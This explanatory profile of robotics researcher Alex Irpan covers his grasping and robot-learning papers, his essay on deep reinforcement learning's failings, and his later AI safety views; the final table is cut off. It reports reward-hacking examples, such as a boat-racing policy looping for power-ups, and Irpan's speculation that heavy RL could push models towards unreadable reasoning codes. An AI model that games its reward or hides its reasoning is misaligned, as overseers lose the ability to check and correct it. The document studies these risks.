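# Alex Irpan: From Berkeley to Google Robotics to AI Safety

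## Who is Alex Irpan, and how did he get from Berkeley to Google?

Alex Irpan is a machine learning researcher who worked on robot learning at Google for about eight years before moving in July 2024 to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. He graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 and joined Google that summer through a one-year research training programme. He has written a blog, Sorta Insightful, since August 2015, and many people in the field know him first for its most popular post, the 2018 essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet". Irpan (2026) marked eleven years of blogging in August 2026 and observed, with some dismay, that most of the past year's posts concerned AI in some way.

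### Learning to pick up a block

Most of his research deals with how a machine can learn to choose good actions. For example, a robot arm picking up a wooden block receives a camera image several times a second. A rule called the policy turns each image into a motor command, such as moving left, lowering the gripper or closing it. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers.

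In reinforcement learning (RL), the arm learns a good policy by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour; here it might give 1 if the block ends up in the air and 0 otherwise. The arm makes thousands of attempts, nearly all of them useless at first, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to a reward more likely. "Deep RL" means RL in which a neural network chooses the actions. In imitation learning, which needs no reward function, a person steers the arm through the task a few hundred times. The engineers record each camera image and the person's action at that moment, and the network learns to output the same action for a similar image.

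With RL, the arm may flail for a very long time before it lifts the block even once. A badly chosen reward formula can also teach it the wrong behavior. If touching the block earns the point, the arm will learn to touch it and stop. Imitation gives results sooner, but it offers no obvious way to do better than the person being copied. Irpan has said that he likes RL best of the methods in robotics because it is general and could exceed human ability, though he grants that imitation learning is easier to debug.

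### Berkeley, 2014 to 2016

Irpan writes on his site's About page that he graduated from Berkeley's computer science programme. DeepAI's short profile, *Alex Irpan*, lists the degree as a B.S. in mathematics and computer science, and also lists summer internships at Robinhood, Facebook and Khan Academy. In a post looking back on his choice of career, Irpan (2021) writes that he initially planned to study both subjects and preferred theory. He was still taking a graduate course in theoretical cryptography in autumn 2015, and he mentions it in *Lessons Learned After Six Months of Blogging* and the posts around it as the source of one of his first technical articles.

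Irpan began working on robotics in September 2014, when he joined the Robot Learning Lab as an undergraduate researcher. Pieter Abbeel, the professor who led the lab, mentored him, and he worked most closely with John Schulman, then a doctoral student and later a co-founder of OpenAI. He arrived as Abbeel's group was moving from hand-designed robot control to neural networks that took in camera pixels and put out motor commands. Sergey Levine, a postdoctoral researcher there, published work of this kind with colleagues in 2015, while Schulman was developing reinforcement learning algorithms that kept a policy from changing too much in a single update.

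As a newcomer, Irpan did not feel part of any of this. In *How Do You Feel About Grad School?*, Irpan (2016) recalls that a graduate student asked him on his first day whether he had heard of neural nets, and he had not. He settled on combining RL with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that picks a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations and spending most effort on the promising ones. It took him two weeks to start writing code, another week to make it work, and one more to understand why it worked.

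By January 2015 he had a program that taught itself rules of thumb for Connect Four and beat him more than half the time. Then the experiments became too slow to run. He also found one of his ideas in a seven-year-old paper, while a 2014 paper reported work along the same lines as his Connect Four program that had hit the same computational barrier and overcome it with more computing power. When DeepMind, then a separate laboratory owned by Google, announced its Go program AlphaGo in January 2016, Irpan (2016) found it very impressive but not surprising, because he knew the research it built on from his two semesters of work.

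One piece of his student research survives as a full manuscript, *Exploring Boosted Neural Nets for Rubik's Cube Solving* (Irpan, 2016). In it, he studied how well a network could solve the cube with almost no built-in knowledge of it. He made training data by scrambling a solved cube with random turns, then reversing the sequence to get moves that solve the scrambled cube. The network received the colours of the 54 stickers and had to choose the next move from 12 possible face turns. This is imitation learning, with the reversed scrambles as demonstrations.

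Irpan wanted to test whether boosting would help. Boosting trains a series of weak predictors, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Since new cubes were very easy to generate, he designed a variant that replaced part of the training set with fresh examples in every round. The boosted version was less accurate and took longer to train, choosing the right move 67.56% of the time after 366 minutes, compared with 72.26% after 237 minutes for an ordinary network. He called these "resounding negative results" and had a plausible explanation. Boosting works best with hundreds of predictors that are quick to train and disagree with one another. He had time for only 20, all snapshots of a single network as it trained, and he could not find one cube on which their preferred moves differed. He also saw a flaw in the set-up, because a scrambled cube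 has many solutions and his training counted only one of them as correct. He suggested that RL would suit the problem better. A footer marks the manuscript as submitted to NIPS 2016, a leading machine learning conference, but Irpan later wrote that his undergraduate research was never good enough to publish.

By then he had decided against a doctorate. In December 2015 he emailed his professor to say that he would not apply that year. He doubted his ability, but he doubted his motivation more. He enjoyed following research, but producing it every semester wore him down. Money also mattered somewhat, since Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science graduates started at an average of $108,000 in 2014. His most practical argument was that he would probably want a job in an industrial laboratory after a PhD anyway, so the degree would be five or six years of preparation for it. Within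 about six months he had such a job.

### The Google Brain Residency

Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, it announced a 12-month residency in October 2015 for people early in a research career, with the first group to start in June 2016. Metz and Liu (2017), both members of that first class, write in *The Google Brain Residency Program* that it was meant to let people from varied backgrounds dive into machine learning research. The residents had published more than 30 papers by the end of their year in July 2017. Many stayed on at Brain as employees, and others left for doctoral programmes.

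Colin Raffel, who joined the same class straight after a PhD, compared the residency to a year of doctoral study without the university. He read papers for an hour or two in the morning, ran experiments for the rest of the day and reported to people who acted as advisers. The main difference was that a resident could easily start experiments on dozens or even hundreds of graphics processors. That must have been a welcome change for Irpan, whose Connect Four project had ended for lack of computing time.

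Irpan took the place as a "1 year trial run" for a research career. He acknowledges that he was lucky, since companies were hiring frantically and Google's programme was new, which made it easier to get into than it later became. When the year ended he stayed, planning to publish enough in industry to equal a PhD, which he considered a riskier route. In 2021 he judged that he had come out ahead, with much better pay than a doctoral student and slightly less freedom than at a top university department. He also thought there was a real chance that a PhD would have taken him into learning theory and away from robots.

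Accounts differ on when Irpan's robotics work began. According to DeepAI, he completed the residency in 2017 and then worked on the Brain robotics team. Irpan, writing just after his move in 2024, counts eight years on the robotics team, which puts his start in 2016 and includes the residency year. He was certainly doing robotics before the residency ended, since *My First First-Author Paper* (Irpan, 2017) dates the start of his first big robot project to about March 2017.

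Irpan's team changed its name while he was on it. His colleague Eric Jang (2019) notes in *Lessons from AI Research Projects* that Google Brain robotics had become Robotics @ Google. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, and by that August Irpan described the robotics team as part of the new organisation. He stayed with the same employer when he later moved to AI safety.

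### Teaching a robot with fake pictures

The project from March 2017 became the paper *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017). Irpan shared first authorship with Konstantinos Bousmalis and Paul Wohlhart, and Levine, by then at Google, was among the twelve authors. The team started from a grasping system that Levine and others had built. Its network took two camera images, one from before the arm came into view and one current, along with a proposed movement of the gripper, and estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. A simple hand-written routine then used those probabilities to steer the arm. The network was trained by supervised learning, which means it learned from examples with known answers, and no RL was involved.

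Training was difficult because it required so many examples. Six robot arms had made about a million grasp attempts on some 1,100 objects, yielding 9.4 million labelled images, and the network trained on all of them succeeded on 67.65% of grasps. Simulation offers the same kind of data at very little cost, so the team ran 1,000 to 2,000 simulated arms at a time and collected around 8 million simulated images.

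Simulated arms succeeded on 70% to 90% of grasps. When the team trained the network on simulated images alone and put it on real robots, success fell to 23.53%. Roboticists call this the reality gap. Bousmalis and Levine (2017) explain in *Closing the Simulation-to-Reality Gap for Deep Robotic Learning* that rendered images have odd regularities, while real ones vary in ways that no renderer reproduces. If a perfectly even shadow, an artifact of the software, helps to predict success in training, the network will rely on it and then make wrong predictions from real camera images.

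The team's remedy, GraspGAN, makes the simulated images more realistic before the grasping network learns from them. It trains two networks against each other. A generator alters the simulated images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image came from a real camera. Each improves in response to the other until the altered images are hard to tell from real ones. The generator must also preserve the scene, because if it moved the block two centimetres to the left, the image would no longer match the record of whether the grasp succeeded. The training therefore penalises the generator for straying far from the original pixels, and makes it predict which pixels belong to the arm, the tray, the objects and the background. It also adds a penalty when the grasping network responds differently to the original and altered images.

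The team then trained the grasping network on real and repainted images together, while encouraging it to form internal features that did not distinguish between the two. They tested each version with 612 real grasps on 36 objects not used in training. The table gives success rates from Bousmalis and colleagues.

| Labelled real images in training | Real images only | With simulated images, unaltered | With simulated images, GraspGAN |
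|---|---|---|---|
| 9,402,875 | 67.65% | 73.63% | 76.67% |
| 1,880,363 | 64.93% | 69.61% | 74.07% |
| 939,777 | 62.75% | 65.20% | 70.70% |
| 188,094 | 35.46% | 58.38% | 68.51% |
| 93,841 | 31.13% | 39.86% | 59.95% |
| None | – | 23.53% | 63.40% |

The paper's headline claim of needing up to 50 times less real data is based on two grasp success rates: 68.51% when training used simulation and a fiftieth of the real images, and 67.65% when it used the full real set. With 612 grasps per test, a gap of less than one percentage point is well within chance, so the two approaches did about equally well. The claim slightly overstates the saving, because the team used a further 94,000 labelled real images to choose among trained models. Counting those on both sides reduces the factor from 50 to about 34, which still saves a great deal of robot time.

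Much of the gain at that level came from adding simulated images, which raised success from 35% to 58%; GraspGAN and the feature training added the last ten points. With no labelled real images, the adaptation accounted for nearly all of the gain. However, the generator had still learned from all 9 million or so real images, without their labels, and robots had to collect those images. With 939,777 real images, GraspGAN was not the best choice; randomly varying the simulator's colours, textures and lighting, combined with the feature training, reached 74.88%.

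The team found that random shapes made by sticking blocks together gave better results than realistic 3D models of household objects in all four comparisons, so researchers would not need to pay digital artists for realistic models. GraspGAN's main limit was that it corrected how the simulated world looked but not errors in its physics, such as the wrong friction for a plastic bottle.

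## What did he work on in eight years of robotics?

After the 2017 grasping project, Irpan's robotics papers repeatedly addressed the problem of how a robot can learn useful skills from the amount of data a laboratory can realistically collect. Until 2021 he worked in small teams and was listed near the top of the author list. He was second of eleven authors on QT-Opt, first of six on a paper about evaluating policies, and joint first of eight on BC-Z. From 2022 he was one of dozens. SayCan, RT-1, RT-2 and AutoRT each have between 27 and 54 authors, listed alphabetically, so his role is clear only from the contribution statements.

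Sergey Levine co-wrote all seven papers with Irpan, as well as the one from 2017. Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Kanishka Rao of Google each worked on five, Julian Ibarz and Dmitry Kalashnikov each on four, and Eric Jang on three. Konstantinos Bousmalis, Irpan's co-first author in 2017, also worked on the evaluation paper.

### QT-Opt

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the 2017 project's supervised learning with RL, so that the arm could learn moves that only help several steps later.

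The system learns a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Here s is mainly the camera image and a is a movement of the gripper. After each recorded movement, the training algorithm computes a target and adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to it:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ the arm could take there. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and lifting the block earns 1, the value of the final movement approaches 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The early movements that made the lift possible therefore get credit for it too. The team computed the targets from two older copies of the network and used the lower estimate, which made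 training more stable.

Finding the highest-scoring move is easy in a board game, where a program can score every legal move, but a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. Other researchers had trained a second network to propose the best action, but such pairs of networks are often unstable. QT-Opt instead scores 64 random movements with the Q-function, keeps the best six, draws 64 new ones from a bell curve fitted to those six, and picks the best of the second batch. It does this both to compute training targets and to move the real arm.

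Seven robot arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, which took about 800 hours of robot time. The first data came from a hand-written routine that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, and the learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50%. Each arm scored its grasps by dropping whatever it had picked up and comparing camera images, so the arms could run unattended at night and on weekends.

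In the main test, each arm made 102 attempts to grasp objects that were not used in training. A policy trained only on the stored attempts succeeded 87% of the time. Its success rate rose to 96% after further training, during which the arms made another 28,000 attempts using the current policy. The older method of Levine and others, which the 2017 project started from, succeeded 78% of the time when trained on its own larger dataset and 67% when trained on data adapted from QT-Opt's.

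Some of that gain may not have come from RL. QT-Opt's policy also decided when to open and close the gripper, which the older policy did not, and it received the gripper's state and height as well as the image. In a separate experiment on stored data, those two extra inputs alone raised success from 53% to 70%. RL is a natural explanation for some of the behaviour, though. Without being programmed to, the arm knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, separated blocks before picking one up, and went after a ball that rolled away. In dense clutter it sometimes regrasped repeatedly.

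QT-Opt needed several hundred thousand attempts to learn a single skill, which fits fairly well with the essay Irpan published that same year on the failings of deep RL.

### Judging a policy without running it

Training of this kind produces many candidate policies, saved at different stages and with different settings, and researchers have to choose among them. The QT-Opt test took 714 real grasps for one policy, so comparing fifteen that way would take more than 10,000. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), Irpan, Rao and colleagues looked for a way to rank policies using only attempts that other policies had already made.

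Two standard approaches did not suit the problem. One reweights old data by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, but a policy that always takes its best action gives nearly every recorded action a probability of zero. The other simulates the policy inside a learned model of the world, but models that predict camera images were not accurate enough.

Irpan's team restricted the problem to tasks that end in success or failure, and classed each action as feasible or catastrophic. An action is feasible if a perfect policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic otherwise. Pushing the block against the wall of the bin may be feasible, while ending the attempt with an empty gripper is catastrophic. If a policy makes its first catastrophic choice at an average rate of ε per step over T steps, and chance makes success impossible after a feasible action with probability at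 most c, its success rate is at least 1 − T(ε + c). With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and c = 0, that guarantees 80% success. The guarantee is loose, since it falls to zero at a 5% error rate, but it shows why telling the two classes apart matters.

The difficulty is that nobody has labelled the catastrophic actions. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible, because the attempt succeeded. A failed attempt may contain nineteen good movements and one fatal one, with no record of which was which. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled data, and methods exist for estimating a classifier's errors from it. Irpan and his co-authors applied them with the Q-function as the classifier, and arrived at two scores:

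- **OPC** is the share of actions from successful attempts that the Q-function rates above a threshold, minus the share of all recorded actions that it rates above the same threshold. Each Q-function gets the threshold that gives it the highest score.
- **SoftOPC** is the average Q-value of actions from successful attempts, minus the average Q-value of all recorded actions.

A small example with invented numbers shows how they work. There are five stored attempts, two successful and three failed, with two actions each. Two policies' Q-functions each rate all ten actions.

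| | Q-values, successful attempts | Q-values, failed attempts | OPC | SoftOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Policy B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 |

Policy B's Q-function gives the successful actions slightly higher values than A's does, but it gives the failures values nearly as high. A does better on both scores. A's Q-function gives 0.6 to one action from a failed attempt, but this need not be a mistake, because the action may have been good, with the failure caused by a later slip.

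Older measures scored a Q-function by how accurately it predicted the final outcome. That can mislead, because a policy uses only the ranking of actions. Halving every Q-value would make the predictions wrong but wouldn't change the robot's behavior.

For the real-world test, the team took 15 grasping policies with success rates from 17% to 91% and scored them on 4,000 stored attempts. Some of the policies used a method for adapting simulated images that Irpan had developed with Stephen James and others. SoftOPC had an R² of 0.91 with real success, meaning a straight line through the scores accounted for 91% of the variation between policies. Its rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in order, was 0.94. OPC had an R² of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.87, while the best of three older measures had 0.17 and 0.50.

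These results are strong, but the test was narrow. One older measure had a higher R² than both new scores in simulated grasping, at 0.74, but dropped to 0.12 on real robots, so a good correlation in one setting doesn't guarantee a good one in another. Fifteen policies is also a small sample, and a spread from 17% to 91% makes ranking easier than it would be late in a project, when engineers might have to choose between policies at 88% and 91%. The method relies on stored data that covers the situations the new policy will meet, which the team called a strong assumption. It also works badly when outcomes depend mostly on luck. In a toy problem where a random action replaced the chosen one 60% of the time, the correlation almost disappeared.

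### BC-Z

Irpan's next major paper used no RL. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a robot could carry out an instruction for which it had no demonstrations. The team had presented the paper at a conference in 2021. Jang and Irpan contributed equally. With Frederik Ebert, they ran the experiments on different ways of telling the robot what to do.

Seven operators steered 12 robots through 100 tasks, such as standing a bottle upright or placing it in a ceramic bowl. They recorded 25,877 demonstrations in 125 hours of robot time. Each operator stood behind the robot and moved two handheld controllers, tracked by a virtual-reality headset attached to the robot. A language model, which the team left unchanged, turned each written command into 512 numbers. The policy network received those numbers with the camera image and learned to output the operator's movement. Similar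 sentences produce similar numbers, so the numbers for a new command could be close to those for familiar ones.

Fewer than half of the demonstrations were complete performances by a person. In the others, the robot tried the task and the operator took over when it was about to go wrong. These corrections help with a weakness of imitation learning, where a small error takes the robot into a situation no expert got into, so the data contains no example of how to recover. With the same total number of demonstrations, mixing in corrections raised success on one task from 27% to 53%.

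The team kept 29 tasks out of training for testing and tabulated results for 28. Over those 28 tasks, the robot succeeded an average of 38% of the time with one distracting object on the table and 32% with four or five. The headline figure of 44% covers only the 24 tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once, and it matches the easier trials, with one distracting object. When the robot got a video of a person doing the task instead of a sentence, it succeeded 4% of the time.

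The 32% was a substantial result, because the robot reached only 40% on tasks it had trained on. Given a new command, it generally moved towards the right object, then failed in the last centimetre by not closing the gripper or by missing the bowl. Training on many tasks also improved performance on each one. A policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations of one task succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 52% for a policy trained on all the tasks together.

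### Robots with language models

BC-Z used a language model only to encode short commands, while SayCan used a much larger one to plan. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with a list of skills, each labeled with a phrase such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, the language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step, and a value function learned by RL estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is. The system multiplies the two estimates and runs the skill with the highest product. If someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view, picking one up would be useful but impossible, so the robot looks for a sponge first. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, it completed 60% of tasks.

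Irpan was one of the paper's 45 authors. He set up and led the autonomous data collection, in which robots practised without a person steering them, and he checked the data. Jang co-led the team of more than 20 people behind the project.

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which had Irpan among its 51 authors, replaced the separate planner and skills with a single network. The network was a transformer, the type used in modern language models. *RT-1* divided each component of a movement into 256 steps so that the network could output actions as a language model outputs words. The network learned by imitation from about 130,000 demonstrations, which 13 robots had gathered over 17 months. It carried out more than 700 instructions from its training set with 97% success.

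RT-2 started from a model already trained on text and images from the web. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes RT-2 as a vision-language-action model, which learns from both web and robot data and outputs motor commands directly. According to another survey, *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), RT-2 outperformed RT-1 and could use concepts from the web, such as how objects relate to one another, in tasks that were not in the robot data. *RT-2* (2023) lists Irpan, one of its 54 authors, as a contributor to training and evaluation and to infrastructure.

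He had a much larger part in AutoRT, a system for sending robots out to collect varied data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) lists Irpan and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan as equal contributors and corresponding authors, and they are the only two of its 27 authors with a role in every category of the work, from model training to leadership. In AutoRT, a robot drives around an office and photographs what it finds. One model describes the scene, and a language model proposes tasks. A second query to a language model rejects unsuitable tasks and assigns the others to a human operator, a scripted routine or RT-2. In seven months, 53 robots in four buildings recorded 77,000 attempts, with one person usually supervising three to five robots.

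The language models worked under written rules, which the team called a robot constitution. The first three adapt Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being.
2. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first rule.
3. It must obey people, unless this conflicts with the first two.

Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but the team reversed the order because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robot. They also left out Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction, since their robots could do so little. Other rules excluded tasks that needed two arms or involved living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book.

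To test the rules, the team put people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals in front of the robots. When neither query included the rules, 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the filter were safe and feasible, compared with 25 of 30 when both did. In ordinary scenes, the filter caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the rest. The team also relied on physical safeguards, including emergency stops, force limits and a supervisor within sight of the robots.

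AutoRT was also a hard test for RT-2, which succeeded in only 4.7% of 936 attempts in these unfamiliar rooms, compared with 82% for human operators. All these success rates are now historical. Vision-language-action models are an active area of robot learning research in 2026, and papers such as *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) aim to make them handle new combinations of what they have learned.

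### From reinforcement to imitation

RL's role in the papers shrank gradually. QT-Opt used it to train the whole policy. By SayCan, imitation was producing the more successful policies, and RL mainly supplied estimates of whether a skill would work. RT-1 learned entirely from demonstrations. In 2021, the year BC-Z was first presented, Irpan still co-authored *Actionable Models*, a paper led by Yevgen Chebotar on learning robot skills by RL from stored data.

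The tasks partly explain this. Grasping from a bin suits RL unusually well, because the arm can check its own success and start again by dropping the object. For SayCan's kitchen tasks, three people had to watch a video of each attempt and vote on whether it had worked. Unaided practice also yielded little. The robots' 276,000 autonomous attempts added 12,000 usable successes to the imitation data, while people steering the robots added 68,000 demonstrations.

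Yan and Lu, writing for the robot maker Everyday Robots, saw RL and imitation learning as complementary. RL lets a robot improve by itself, but exploration can be unsafe and takes a lot of data, while imitation requires new demonstrations as the range of situations grows. They worked with Google on AW-Opt, an algorithm that combines the two. Roboticists have continued to use RL since then. Jang, who led AI at the robot company 1X Technologies until 2026, lists RL controllers for whole-body movement among his team's work there, along with vision-language-action models.

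In 2024, just after leaving robotics, Irpan wrote that RL had originally dominated robot learning because it led to the highest success rates. Over the years, imitation learning largely displaced it because imitation methods were easier to debug and showed signs of life earlier. He had happily worked on several imitation projects. He still preferred RL, whose main attraction was that it could exceed human ability, but he conceded that this was "not the current bottleneck of robot learning."

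## What has he argued about reinforcement learning and AGI on his blog?

Irpan started his blog, Sorta Insightful, on 18 August 2015. He writes about machine learning, puzzle competitions, video games and the My Little Pony fan community. He hosts the blog on his own domain and has no plans to turn it into a business. On its tenth anniversary, he wrote that he takes it "profoundly unseriously". He had asked a language model for harsh criticism of one post and got the advice to cut half the words. He followed about half of the advice because he wanted to keep the digressions.

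Irpan reports the hours he has spent writing in his anniversary posts. In *Eight Years Later*, he counted almost 190 hours for the year to August 2023, about 170 of them on a single post about helping to write MIT's annual puzzle hunt. The total then fell to 139 hours for nine posts, 93 hours for six posts in the year to August 2025, and 51 hours for another six posts the following year. A post on OpenAI's model o1 had 5,230 views in the year to August 2025, more than twice as many as the other five posts combined, but by 2026 he had stopped checking view counts.

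### "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet"

Irpan (2018) opened *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* by repeating a remark he had made on Facebook that when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. He was working on deep RL himself and expected it to succeed eventually. But researchers published their successes and rarely their failures, so newcomers kept running into the same problems without warning.

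One problem was how much practice deep RL needed. Rainbow DQN, a DeepMind system that learned a Q-function for each of 57 Atari video games, took about 18 million frames per game to reach median human performance. That is around 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. It was still a big improvement on the previous record of 70 million frames, and DeepMind's original 2015 system had not reached that level after 200 million. Irpan accepted that this hardly matters where experience is easy to generate, as in a video game, but in most real-world settings it isn't.

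Other methods often gave better results than RL. In Atari games, standard Monte Carlo tree search easily beat a trained Q-function. For simulated walking robots, a program could plan good movements almost in real time on 2012 hardware, with no training. Irpan acknowledged that these comparisons were unfair, because both methods could use the simulator to check what an action would do, while the RL systems had to learn from experience. But that unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot. Boston Dynamics, the company most people thought of when he mentioned robotics, mostly used classical control methods.

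He gave more examples of the difficulty of writing a reward function than of any other problem. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI had used, the player scored points for passing checkpoints and picking up power-ups. The trained policy collected power-ups over and over instead of finishing the race, because that scored higher. In a block-stacking project, a robot arm's reward depended on the height of a red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

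Engineers can close such loopholes by giving reward only for the finished stack, but then an arm that never stacks anything gets no reward to learn from. They can instead keep adding terms to the reward formula until the right behaviour appears, but Irpan said he had never felt he learned anything by doing that.

Stories about badly specified goals were already common among people worried about advanced AI. In the best known, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal at the expense of everything else. Irpan was sick of these stories. He didn't dispute that a system may exploit a flawed objective, but he saw no reason to speculate about superhuman machines when this happened all the time in ordinary RL experiments.

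Even a good reward function doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Irpan described a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward quickly and ended up travelling on its back. He guessed that it first found that falling forward scored better than standing still, then that pushing hard enough to flip scored slightly better again. By then it was easier to learn to wriggle along upside down than to get up and run. Researchers call this a local optimum, where small changes lower the score even though a very different behaviour would score much better. Irpan thought this happened far more often than clever exploitation of a reward.

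Policies that did learn a task often failed when the situation changed slightly. He gave an example from one of his own papers, in which he and his co-authors trained a policy to play a simple mathematical game against a perfect opponent. It played well against that opponent but did worse against a weaker one, because it had never seen the positions that bad moves lead to.

Finally, results depended heavily on luck. Irpan ran a correct program ten times on one of the simplest standard tasks, balancing a pendulum, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Three runs failed. At that rate, two runs in a row will fail about 9% of the time even if the code has no bugs, so a researcher can't easily tell a mistake from bad luck. When he joined Google Brain, he expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six.

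When he looked for deep RL in practical use, the best examples he could find were two Google projects, one to save power in data centres and one to design neural networks. From the successes in research, he worked out what made a problem suitable:

- The system can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Researchers can start with an easier version of the problem.
- The system can practise against itself.
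- The reward is clear and hard to game, such as a win or a loss.
- If the reward needs intermediate steps, it comes quickly and often.

None of these was necessary, but each one helped. He also listed several ways deep RL might improve, including faster hardware, reward functions learned from human ratings, and better starting knowledge from earlier tasks. Another was to train a system by some other method first and use RL only for fine-tuning, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. He ended by inviting readers to ask him again in a few years.

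### A reply, and what happened next

Two years later, Chen Tessler, who worked at the Technion in Israel, replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had described. Newer algorithms needed less data, could learn from stored attempts or human preferences, and coped better with local optima. Tessler defined "works" to mean that agents could now consistently find good solutions to complex tasks, instead of succeeding with one random seed and failing with the next.

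His examples suggest that RL was still fragile. The usual discount factor of 0.99 suited one simulated robot, but another needed a higher value. On a third, earlier reports had shown a well-known algorithm failing completely, yet it matched the best methods after Tessler adjusted its settings. Irpan also gave some of the credit to running a huge number of attempts in parallel, which makes it practical to use a lot of data but doesn't reduce the amount needed.

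Tessler cited OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube as evidence that agents could handle unfamiliar conditions. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) was less impressed. OpenAI had trained the hand in many randomly varied simulations, and he thought the result mostly reflected a year of human work deciding what to vary. Both had a point, since the hand did cope with the real world but the team's next robot would need much of that work again.

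The larger change came from language models. A company first trains a model to predict text, and can then use RL to adjust its answers. In the most common early method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This combines two of the hopes from the 2018 essay, learned rewards and RL as a fine-tuning step. In January 2024, Irpan wrote that he had got his wish but was not happy about it (Irpan, 2024). People working on RLHF told him that almost any RL algorithm would do if the preference data was good, so there was little reason to search for better algorithms.

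By the end of 2024 he was taking RL's role more seriously. OpenAI had released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The review *OpenAI's o1 “Strawberry”* quotes the company's description of the "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" behind it. Mathematics and programming, where o1 was strongest, meet several of Irpan's 2018 conditions. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests, and the model can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. It also starts with extensive knowledge from earlier training, so it doesn't begin with near-random attempts the way a new robot policy does.

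Companies have since looked for other kinds of work that fit this pattern. Sloan (2026) observed in November that large AI companies appeared to be buying RL environments for 3D modelling and game development. An RL environment is software in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

The essay's title is therefore out of date. RL became useful to language models largely in the way Irpan had hoped, with other methods supplying the starting knowledge. His complaint about how much data RL needs matters less for a model that practises on a computer, though it still applies to a robot picking up real blocks. His warning about reward functions has held up best, and he returned to it when he wrote about o1.

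### o1 and the return of RL

Irpan (2024) published his post on o1 in December, three months after the model's release. He saw the main advance as a new way to use computing power. Besides training a model for longer, a company could improve it by letting it work longer on each question.

He illustrated this with an older paper by Andy Jones on the board game Hex. Jones had found that a program could play equally well with a tenth of the training computation if it used 15 times as much on each move. If training costs $1 million and a move costs one cent, this exchange saves $900,000 and raises the price of a move to 15 cents. Irpan thought the exchange was so obviously worthwhile that every researcher who believed in scaling should look into it, although he expected much worse exchange rates outside games. His comparison leaves out how often people use the program. The extra 14 cents per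 move would cancel the saving after about 6.4 million moves, so the exchange is most attractive for hard problems that come up rarely.

Irpan had read the paper when it came out and liked it, but had not followed up on what it implied. He supposed this was partly why he was "talking about o1 rather than building o1".

By then he was working on AI safety, and o1 worried him. He compared two hypothetical systems of equal, human-level intelligence, one trained mainly on examples with a little RL at the end and the other trained mostly through RL and search. He thought the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to have the goals its makers intended. He did not explain how he reached those figures or give absolute odds for either system.

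He reasoned that a system trained on human text is more likely to make decisions in human-like ways, and so is easier to supervise. He believed RLHF had worked largely because it includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original, text-trained behaviour. He agreed with the researcher Andrej Karpathy that RLHF is barely RL. With much heavier RL, good behaviour depends more on the reward function, and he had spent much of the 2018 essay on how reward functions go wrong.

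Some users had noticed fragments of Chinese or Sanskrit in the summaries of o1's reasoning, and Irpan offered an explanation that he labelled as speculation. Someone describing 25 objects that combine five colours with five shapes needs two words for each, such as "red circle", if they can remember only ten words. If they can remember 25, they need only one word for each object. A large model has plenty of memory but limited space for its reasoning, so RL may push it towards compact codes that people can't read. That would make it harder to check its reasoning for signs of a bad plan.

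### When might AGI arrive?

Irpan has published three sets of predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do at least 95% of paid work at least as well as people can. In 2024 he added that this could mean either 95% of everyone's work or all the work of 95% of people. The table shows the year by which he thought AGI had each given chance of arriving.

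| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in August 2020 | Forecast in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
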